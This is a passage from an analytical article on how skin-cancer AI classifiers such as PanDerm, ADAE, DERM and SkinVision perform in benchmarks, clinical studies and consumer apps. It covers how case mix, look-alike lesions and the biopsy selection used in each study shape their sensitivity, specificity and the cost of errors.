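At this threshold, though, PanDerm's sensitivity was only about 70%. In a group of 100 cancers and 100 benign lesions, it would miss about 30 cancers and wrongly flag six benign lesions. The published summaries don't give its specificity at a lower threshold.

Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) says that physicians had higher sensitivity than the AI. If the other figures are correct, this can't be true of the average physician, because a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a specificity of 65% imply a sensitivity of only 65%. It may be true of the most experienced physicians, who had the highest sensitivity of any group.

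Some of PanDerm's errors had causes other than look-alikes. Many of the cancers it missed seemed to be on the hands and feet, and Anriot and colleagues, whom McNulty quotes, suggest that public training sets contain too few melanomas from those sites. They also say the lower accuracy of the version that used clinical photographs was probably due to its training on close-ups, since the test photographs were taken from further away. Most of the physicians were French and most of the patients were of European origin, so the results for both PanDerm and the physicians may not hold for darker skin.

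### Images that networks and experts both misjudge

Some lesions may be impossible to diagnose from an image. There is a hint of this in the larger test by Brinker and colleagues, where the network missed 71 of the 402 melanomas and the dermatologists' majority vote missed 132. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had about 23 missed melanomas in common, but they had 38.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) studied this overlap in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five types of convolutional network on the images from ISIC's 2019 competition, dividing the images into five parts so that they could test every network type on images it had not trained on. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 images, about 3% of the total. To find out how many errors all five would share by chance, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping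 its number of errors the same. The shuffles typically produced between zero and three shared errors.

The networks were trained on the same images, so they could have shared weaknesses. Cino and colleagues therefore showed 190 of the difficult images, mixed with 80 that every network had diagnosed correctly, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists could also see patient information. The table covers the images on which a majority agreed on a diagnosis.

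| Dermatologists' majority diagnosis | Images every network got wrong | Images every network got right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 of 152 (30%) | 49 of 74 (66%) |
| Melanomas recognised | 31 of 58 | 9 of 10 |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 0 of 14 | 5 of 8 |
| Moles and benign keratoses called melanoma | 23 of 48 | 4 of 20 |

The dermatologists did far worse on the images the networks had misclassified than on the control images, and they also agreed with one another less. They called nearly half of the difficult moles and benign keratoses melanoma, which means many of these lesions were look-alikes for people as well as for software. The gap is larger than it would have been with typical images as controls, because the control images were easy for every network.

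Biopsy records also support this. Of the 823 difficult images, 254 came from HAM10000, and pathology had confirmed the diagnosis in 245 of those (96%), compared with 53% of HAM10000 as a whole. By these figures, all five networks failed on the same 4.6% of the biopsied images but only 0.2% of the others. Look-alikes are only part of the reason for this difference. All the cancers were biopsied, and most of the unbiopsied images show moles, the most common diagnosis in the networks' training images.

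Poor photographs explain some of the failures. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise poor to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group. The abstract's description of image quality as a "primary driver" of the errors seems too strong, because even if all 18 had been in the difficult group, they would have made up less than a tenth of it.

These results support an argument that a developer could make about a low score on look-alikes. If nobody can tell a particular keratosis from a melanoma in a photograph, a model's mistake reflects the limits of the image rather than a defect in the model. *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2023) notes that agreement among specialists remains poor even on the dermoscopic features they look for, including those that matter most clinically.

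But an image that experts misdiagnose may still contain enough information for a correct diagnosis. In the test by Brinker and colleagues, the network recognised 94 melanomas that most dermatologists had missed. Spitz tumours are growths that can resemble melanoma even under a microscope. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, four pathologists averaged 77% accuracy at telling them from conventional melanomas on tissue images. An AI model reached 89%, though its lead was statistically significant over only one of the four. In the study by Cino and colleagues, the dermatologists could also still partly distinguish melanoma on the difficult images, diagnosing it in 53% of the melanomas and 35% of the other lesions.

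Comparing the model with doctors on the same images is a practical way to test the developer's reply. A low score is more likely to reflect a defect in the model if the doctors do clearly better, as they did on conditions missing from the training images in ISIC's 2019 competition. If both do badly, the images may not show enough to make the diagnosis, or both may be missing something that a better model could learn to detect.

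Images that nobody can diagnose reliably also make differences between readers look smaller. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the clear images in a test and dermatologists on 85%, and both are right on half of the unclear ones. If half of the images are unclear, the overall scores are 72.5% and 67.5%, so the model's lead falls from ten points to five. Removing the unclear images would restore the ten-point lead, but it would also raise the model's score by more than 20 points and leave out many of the lesions on which a doctor would want help. A patient with such a lesion needs to know how often the model is wrong, even when the errors are due to the image rather than the model.

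## Clinical studies and products in use

Researchers have also tested skin-cancer classifiers on lesions from patients who came to a clinic. If look-alikes matter as much as the earlier tests suggest, specificity should be lowest in studies where a dermatologist had already decided to biopsy every benign lesion, higher where family doctors chose the lesions, and highest where the study added spots that had worried nobody. The clinical results mostly follow that order.

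### Lesions already chosen for biopsy

The PROVE-AI study gives the clearest comparison between a benchmark score and results in a clinic. It tested ADAE, the melanoma algorithm that won ISIC's 2020 competition, which 3,308 teams entered. The study covered 435 patients at clinics in New York and New Jersey between September 2021 and June 2022. Their dermatologists had decided to biopsy 603 lesions to rule out melanoma, and 95 of those lesions were melanomas.

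| Images | ADAE's AUC |
|---|---|
| 2020 competition, whole test set | 0.949 |
| 2020 competition, images with a pathology result | 0.854 |
| PROVE-AI patients, all lesions biopsied | 0.857 |

ADAE's entire drop in score occurred when the researchers left out the competition images without pathology. Testing it on new patients lowered the score no further. Diagnosing melanoma requires a biopsy, so almost all the images left out must have been benign. If both competition scores used the same melanomas, the weighted-average formula implies that biopsied lesions made up at most 35% of the competition's benign images.

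Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer centre that ran PROVE-AI, had also supplied some of the competition's images, so the similar AUCs of 0.854 and 0.857 do not show that ADAE would do as well elsewhere. On the MIDAS images from Stanford and Cleveland, its AUC was a little lower, at 0.82.

At the threshold where it had caught 95% of the competition's melanomas, ADAE still had a sensitivity of 96.8%, but a specificity of only 37.4%. It flagged 45% of the moles, 74% of the seborrhoeic keratoses, 87% of the lentigines (flat brown spots) and 92% of the actinic keratoses. It also flagged all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which counted as errors because the target was melanoma. Excluding them would raise specificity only to 39%.

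The researchers also checked 408 similar biopsies from the same period that were not part of the study. ADAE's specificity on those was 35%, so selective recruitment is unlikely to explain the low figure.

ADAE's specificity also depended on which dermatologist had chosen the lesions. The table covers the five who contributed the most.

| Dermatologist | Lesions biopsied | Biopsies per melanoma found | ADAE's specificity |
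|---|---|---|---|
| A | 389 | 16.9 | 45% |
| B | 91 | 3.5 | 23% |
| C | 22 | 2.0 | 9% |
| D | 56 | 1.9 | 0% |
| E | 28 | No melanomas found | 21% |

Dermatologist A biopsied many lesions that turned out not to be melanoma, and ADAE flagged only slightly more than half of them. Dermatologist D biopsied far more selectively, and ADAE flagged all 27 lesions that were not melanoma. When a doctor biopsies only the most suspicious lesions, the benign ones in the test are harder to tell from melanoma. Dermatologist E's results don't fit this pattern, and patients may also have differed between dermatologists. Across the study, specificity was 24% in people aged 65 or over and 46% in younger people.

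### DERM in British hospitals

In Britain, family doctors urgently refer patients with suspicious lesions to hospital. Only 6.5% of the more than 500,000 urgent referrals in 2019/20 led to a skin cancer diagnosis. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to sort these referrals so that fewer patients need to see a specialist.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months at an NHS trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. DERM assessed 1,230 lesions, of which 353 had both a DERM diagnosis and a pathology result.

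| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Exact diagnosis correct (318 lesions) | 28.6% | 61.6% |

These percentages imply that 148 of the 353 lesions were cancers and 205 were benign, and that DERM cleared only 43 of the benign ones. But a dermatologist had thought all 205 worth a biopsy, so the 21% leaves out the referred lesions that a dermatologist dismissed without one, which were probably easier to clear.

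The study's other counts put DERM's specificity between roughly 35% and 81% across all the referrals it could assess. DERM gave a diagnosis for 1,022 lesions, of which about 874 were harmless if doctors missed no cancers among the unbiopsied ones. It apparently judged 311 lesions benign, including four cancers, so it cleared at least 307 of the 874 harmless lesions, which gives the lower limit. It flagged at least 162 harmless lesions, those that were biopsied, which gives the upper limit. The range is wide because the counts don't show how many of the remaining lesions DERM labelled as cancer and how many as actinic keratosis, which the study did not count as cancer.

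The comparison with dermatologists is uneven because they had already seen DERM's report, and the researchers scored only the first diagnosis on each biopsy request. Even when a dermatologist's first diagnosis for a cancer was benign, they had still ordered the biopsy that found it. DERM's rate of exact diagnoses is low partly because it is designed to report the most serious condition that scores above its threshold. It may therefore label a mole "melanoma" even when the chance of melanoma is small.

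The trust did not let DERM discharge anyone by itself. A dermatologist reviewed the images of the 311 lesions, discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Doctors biopsied 35 of those 80 and found one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas that DERM had judged benign. Nobody biopsied the other 276 lesions, so DERM may have missed more cancers. It also labelled an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas as actinic keratoses. Those patients got a clinic appointment, but a service that gave actinic keratoses low priority might have made them wait.

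#### Company-led studies

Two prospective studies led by a Skin Analytics employee tested DERM on broader groups of lesions. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM-003, which covered 585 lesions that dermatologists at four hospital trusts had found suspicious. Doctors biopsied about two thirds of the lesions.

The company's laboratory data had suggested an AUC of 0.98 for both squamous and basal cell carcinoma. On the biopsied lesions, DERM had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the cancer and the phone, and the study missed its target of an AUC above 0.9. The laboratory images may have contained easier lesions, but they may also have been clearer or more similar to DERM's training images.

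In DERM-003, adding the unbiopsied lesions raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 for basal cell carcinoma and by less than 0.01 for melanoma. In the earlier UK trial by Phillips and colleagues, adding control lesions raised DERM's AUC for melanoma by 0.05 to 0.08. The larger increase makes sense, because those controls had worried nobody, while the unbiopsied lesions in DERM-003 had looked suspicious to a dermatologist.

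The other study had some of the best results for any product in clinical use. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, tested DERM on 789 lesions that family doctors had referred to a London hospital between February 2020 and August 2021. Only 67 were cancers. By the doctors' clinical diagnoses, a third of the lesions were ordinary moles, a fifth were seborrhoeic keratoses and about 4% were atypical moles. At the thresholds then used in live services, DERM had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 73%.

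The next table sets these results beside those from Greater Manchester.

| Lesions tested | Share of non-cancerous lesions biopsied | DERM's sensitivity | DERM's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester, biopsied lesions only | 100% | 95% | 21% |
| DERM-003, suspicious to a dermatologist | 49% | 95–96% | 42–55% |
| London, referred by family doctors | 24% | 94% | 73% |

Specificity rises as the share of biopsied lesions falls. Differences in case mix could explain most of this. If DERM cleared 21% of biopsied benign lesions and 90% of the others everywhere, its specificity would be 73% in London and 56% in DERM-003. But the thresholds, phones and patients also differed (the median age, for example, was 51 in London and 73 in DERM-003), so the table is not proof that case mix was the cause.

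The London study's headline result was better still, with DERM reaching 83% specificity at a stricter threshold, compared with 72% for dermatologists who reviewed the images remotely. The study aimed to compare the two at equal sensitivity, but the dermatologists' sensitivity was 97% and DERM's was 91%. At the thresholds in live use, DERM's lead in specificity almost disappeared, and it still caught two fewer cancers than the dermatologists. With only 67 cancers, that two-cancer difference could easily be chance.

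The researchers excluded some difficult cancers from the London analysis: three melanomas and four squamous cell carcinomas that were too large for the lens, lay on a scar or had no usable image. Eight melanomas remained. Nobody followed up the 35 lesions that DERM classified as malignant at its live thresholds but the dermatologists discharged. Any cancers among them would count as false alarms by DERM, not as misses by the dermatologists.

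Four of the London study's ten authors worked for Skin Analytics. Company employees also helped write a larger 2023 evaluation of DERM in live services. Marsden and colleagues cite that evaluation when they state that DERM's sensitivity was even higher in live services than in DERM-003. The Greater Manchester authors list only hospital, university and NHS affiliations. Company involvement doesn't make the London result wrong, and the London study's easier case mix is enough to explain much of the gap between the two specificities.

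#### Use without human review

By the time of the London paper, hospitals had used DERM to assess more than 81,000 patients. In April 2022 DERM received the UK safety marking that allows it to make decisions without a doctor. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, carried out an early value assessment of AI tools for the urgent skin cancer pathway. NICE uses this process for promising products that still need more evidence.

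The Greater Manchester researchers cite NICE's assessment as the policy that permits autonomous use, and they argue that removing human review may be premature. The four cancers the software missed support that argument more directly than its 21% specificity does, because autonomous discharge is dangerous when the software wrongly clears a cancer. Low specificity sends too many patients to a dermatologist.

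### Apps for the public

Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a test of ten skin-cancer apps available in April 2026. The study, published on December 1, 2026, used photographs of 110 benign and 83 cancerous or precancerous lesions, all biopsied. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article for the Russian science site N + 1, gives sensitivities from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificities from 0% to 80%. Two apps reached 90% sensitivity and one reached 80% specificity, but none did both.

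An app with a specificity of 0% flagged all 110 benign lesions. It also missed at least three of the 83 cancers and precancers, since no app caught more than 80. Telling every user to see a doctor would have been more accurate, unless the researchers counted failed photographs as errors.

For melanoma alone, two apps had 100% sensitivity, but their specificity was no higher than 15%. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), another app missed all 20 melanomas. Twenty is a small number, but the upper end of the confidence interval for that app's sensitivity is still only about 16%.

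Because doctors had biopsied all the benign lesions, most of the apps would probably have higher specificity on the ordinary spots that users photograph. The low sensitivities are harder to explain this way, because look-alikes affect sensitivity only through the choice of threshold.

#### SkinVision in Basel

*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) shows how one app's specificity changed when the benign lesions were easier to classify. The Swiss study tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions from 114 patients at high risk of melanoma. It included nearly every mole at least 3 mm wide, so most of the lesions had not raised concern. A dermatologist examined each lesion, and two whole-body photography systems scored it with their own neural networks, Moleanalyzer-Pro and DEXI.

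SkinVision rated 224 lesions as high risk, and the dermatologists rated nine as suspicious. The paper reports a 27-fold difference based on rounded percentages, but the counts give a 25-fold difference. Doctors biopsied 61 lesions and found six melanomas, five of which SkinVision had flagged.

| Benign lesions | Number | SkinVision's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Judged benign by the dermatologist and both other networks, not biopsied | 1,129 | 82.9% |
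| Biopsied, no melanoma found | 55 | 60.0% |

The 23-point gap is in the same direction as the 35-point gap in the Dutch study of SkinVision. The 60.0% figure is based on only 55 biopsied benign lesions, but its confidence interval, about 47% to 72%, is still well below 82.9%.

Unlike the lesions in PROVE-AI, these biopsied lesions were chosen partly by software. The study called for a biopsy if the dermatologist was suspicious or if either of the other networks scored the lesion above a cut-off. The dermatologists' specificity on the biopsied lesions was 92.7%, so they had suspected melanoma in only about four of the 55. Most of the other 51 were presumably biopsied because a network had flagged them. The set therefore contained many lesions that software tends to mistake for melanoma, and the dermatologists' lead over SkinVision would probably be smaller on look-alikes chosen by doctors.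 Moleanalyzer-Pro's specificity of 40.0% on the same lesions was also lowered by this selection, since its own false alarms had put many of them in the set.

The paper also gives SkinVision a sensitivity of 41.3%. This is the share it flagged of the 75 lesions that the dermatologist or at least one of the two networks had not judged benign. Most of those that were biopsied were harmless, so the figure doesn't measure the share of melanomas that SkinVision caught.

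#### A phone study with high specificity

*New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting* (Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from a prospective study in Graz, Austria. The researchers tested two networks, Analyze and Detect, on ordinary phone photographs of up to 1,171 lesions in 238 patients. Analyze had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 90.3%. Detect had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 94.9% on a subset of the lesions.

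The case mix helps to explain those figures. Dermatologists chose the lesions and deliberately included clearly benign ones. Of the 165 lesions with a pathology result, 162 were cancers, two were actinic keratoses and one was a scar. The benign labels therefore came almost entirely from two dermatologists agreeing that a lesion looked harmless.

The researchers also counted 168 dysplastic moles as positives, along with cancers and actinic keratoses. Flagging one of these melanoma look-alikes therefore raised sensitivity, although in most other studies it would lower specificity. Sensitivity and specificity can be recalculated from the published counts with the dysplastic moles classed as benign.

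| | Specificity as published | Specificity with dysplastic moles counted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 90.3% | 73.5% |
| Detect | 94.9% | 74.9% |

This recalculation somewhat understates the networks' performance because they gave three levels of risk. Analyze rated 140 of the 168 dysplastic moles as medium risk and only 19 as high. If only a high rating counted as an alarm, its specificity would be about 96% even with the dysplastic moles counted as benign, though it would detect 89% of the cancers. That is a good result, but the moles were ones that dermatologists had been content to monitor for three to six months. The study contains no evidence on moles that looked worrying enough to remove and then proved benign.

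### What the errors cost

A false alarm can lead to an appointment, a biopsy and weeks of worry. In the London study, Marsden and colleagues priced a remote review at £115, a hospital appointment at £163 and a biopsy at £257. They estimated that following DERM's advice would have saved about £107,000 and 178 hours of specialists' time across 688 patients. The estimate covers only reviews, appointments and biopsies and uses the stricter threshold.

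Moving to the live thresholds would have caught two more cancers and raised 72 more false alarms. If each of those led to a single hospital appointment, the extra cost would be about £11,800, or £5,900 per additional cancer found. Few health services would refuse to spend that much to find a melanoma. However, the two additional cancers would have to be weighed against delays to other patients' appointments, and about one in four consultant dermatologist posts in the UK is vacant, according to the London paper.

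An app raises many false alarms when most of its users are healthy. Jahn and colleagues cite a calculation for 100,000 users, 257 of whom have a skin cancer. An app with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would detect about 244 of the cancers and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only 1.2% of its alarms would be correct. At the London price, a remote review of every alarm would cost about £2.3 million. The calculation assumes one photograph per user, and people with many moles would get more alarms. In Basel, SkinVision raised nearly two false alarms per patient. The researchers didn't tell patients or dermatologists the app's results because the large number of false positives could have affected answers to a survey.

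The harm from a missed cancer depends on its type. Basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads. Kränke and colleagues cite estimates that about 4% of patients with squamous cell carcinoma develop metastases and 1.5% die. Five-year survival for melanoma is nearly 100% when the tumour is very thin and below 30% at advanced stages. Kränke and colleagues also cite an Australian study in which treatment cost about A$1,700 a year for early melanoma and A$115,000 for metastatic disease.

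In Greater Manchester, human review of DERM's all-clears found four cancers but required 311 image reviews, 80 appointments and 35 biopsies. At the London prices, that comes to about £58,000, or £14,500 per cancer. Three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which might have been caught at a later visit without serious harm, but a single missed melanoma would strengthen the case for human review.

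PROVE-AI measured the trade-off between needless biopsies and missed melanomas most directly. After seeing ADAE's score for each lesion, the dermatologists said how they would change their plans if they could. Their changes would have avoided biopsies of 171 lesions that were not melanomas but missed four invasive melanomas, or about 43 avoided biopsies for each missed melanoma. Every lesion was still biopsied, so no patient came to harm. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies, the changes have a net benefit equal to avoiding about 16 biopsies per 100 lesions, but they do net harm if a missed melanoma is as bad as 50.

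ADAE had flagged three of those four melanomas, but the dermatologists had decided against a biopsy anyway. Doctors will often overrule a system that also flags most benign lesions. The scores helped the dermatologists rank lesions by risk, raising their AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. But their average estimate of the chance of melanoma also rose, from 20% to 24%, when the true share was 16%.

People who use an app at home have no dermatologist to check its result. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who was not involved in the Northwestern study, told ABC News that such apps can "give you false reassurance or make you overly anxious". An anxious user will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but a user whose melanoma the app has classified as harmless may not see one until the lesion has grown.
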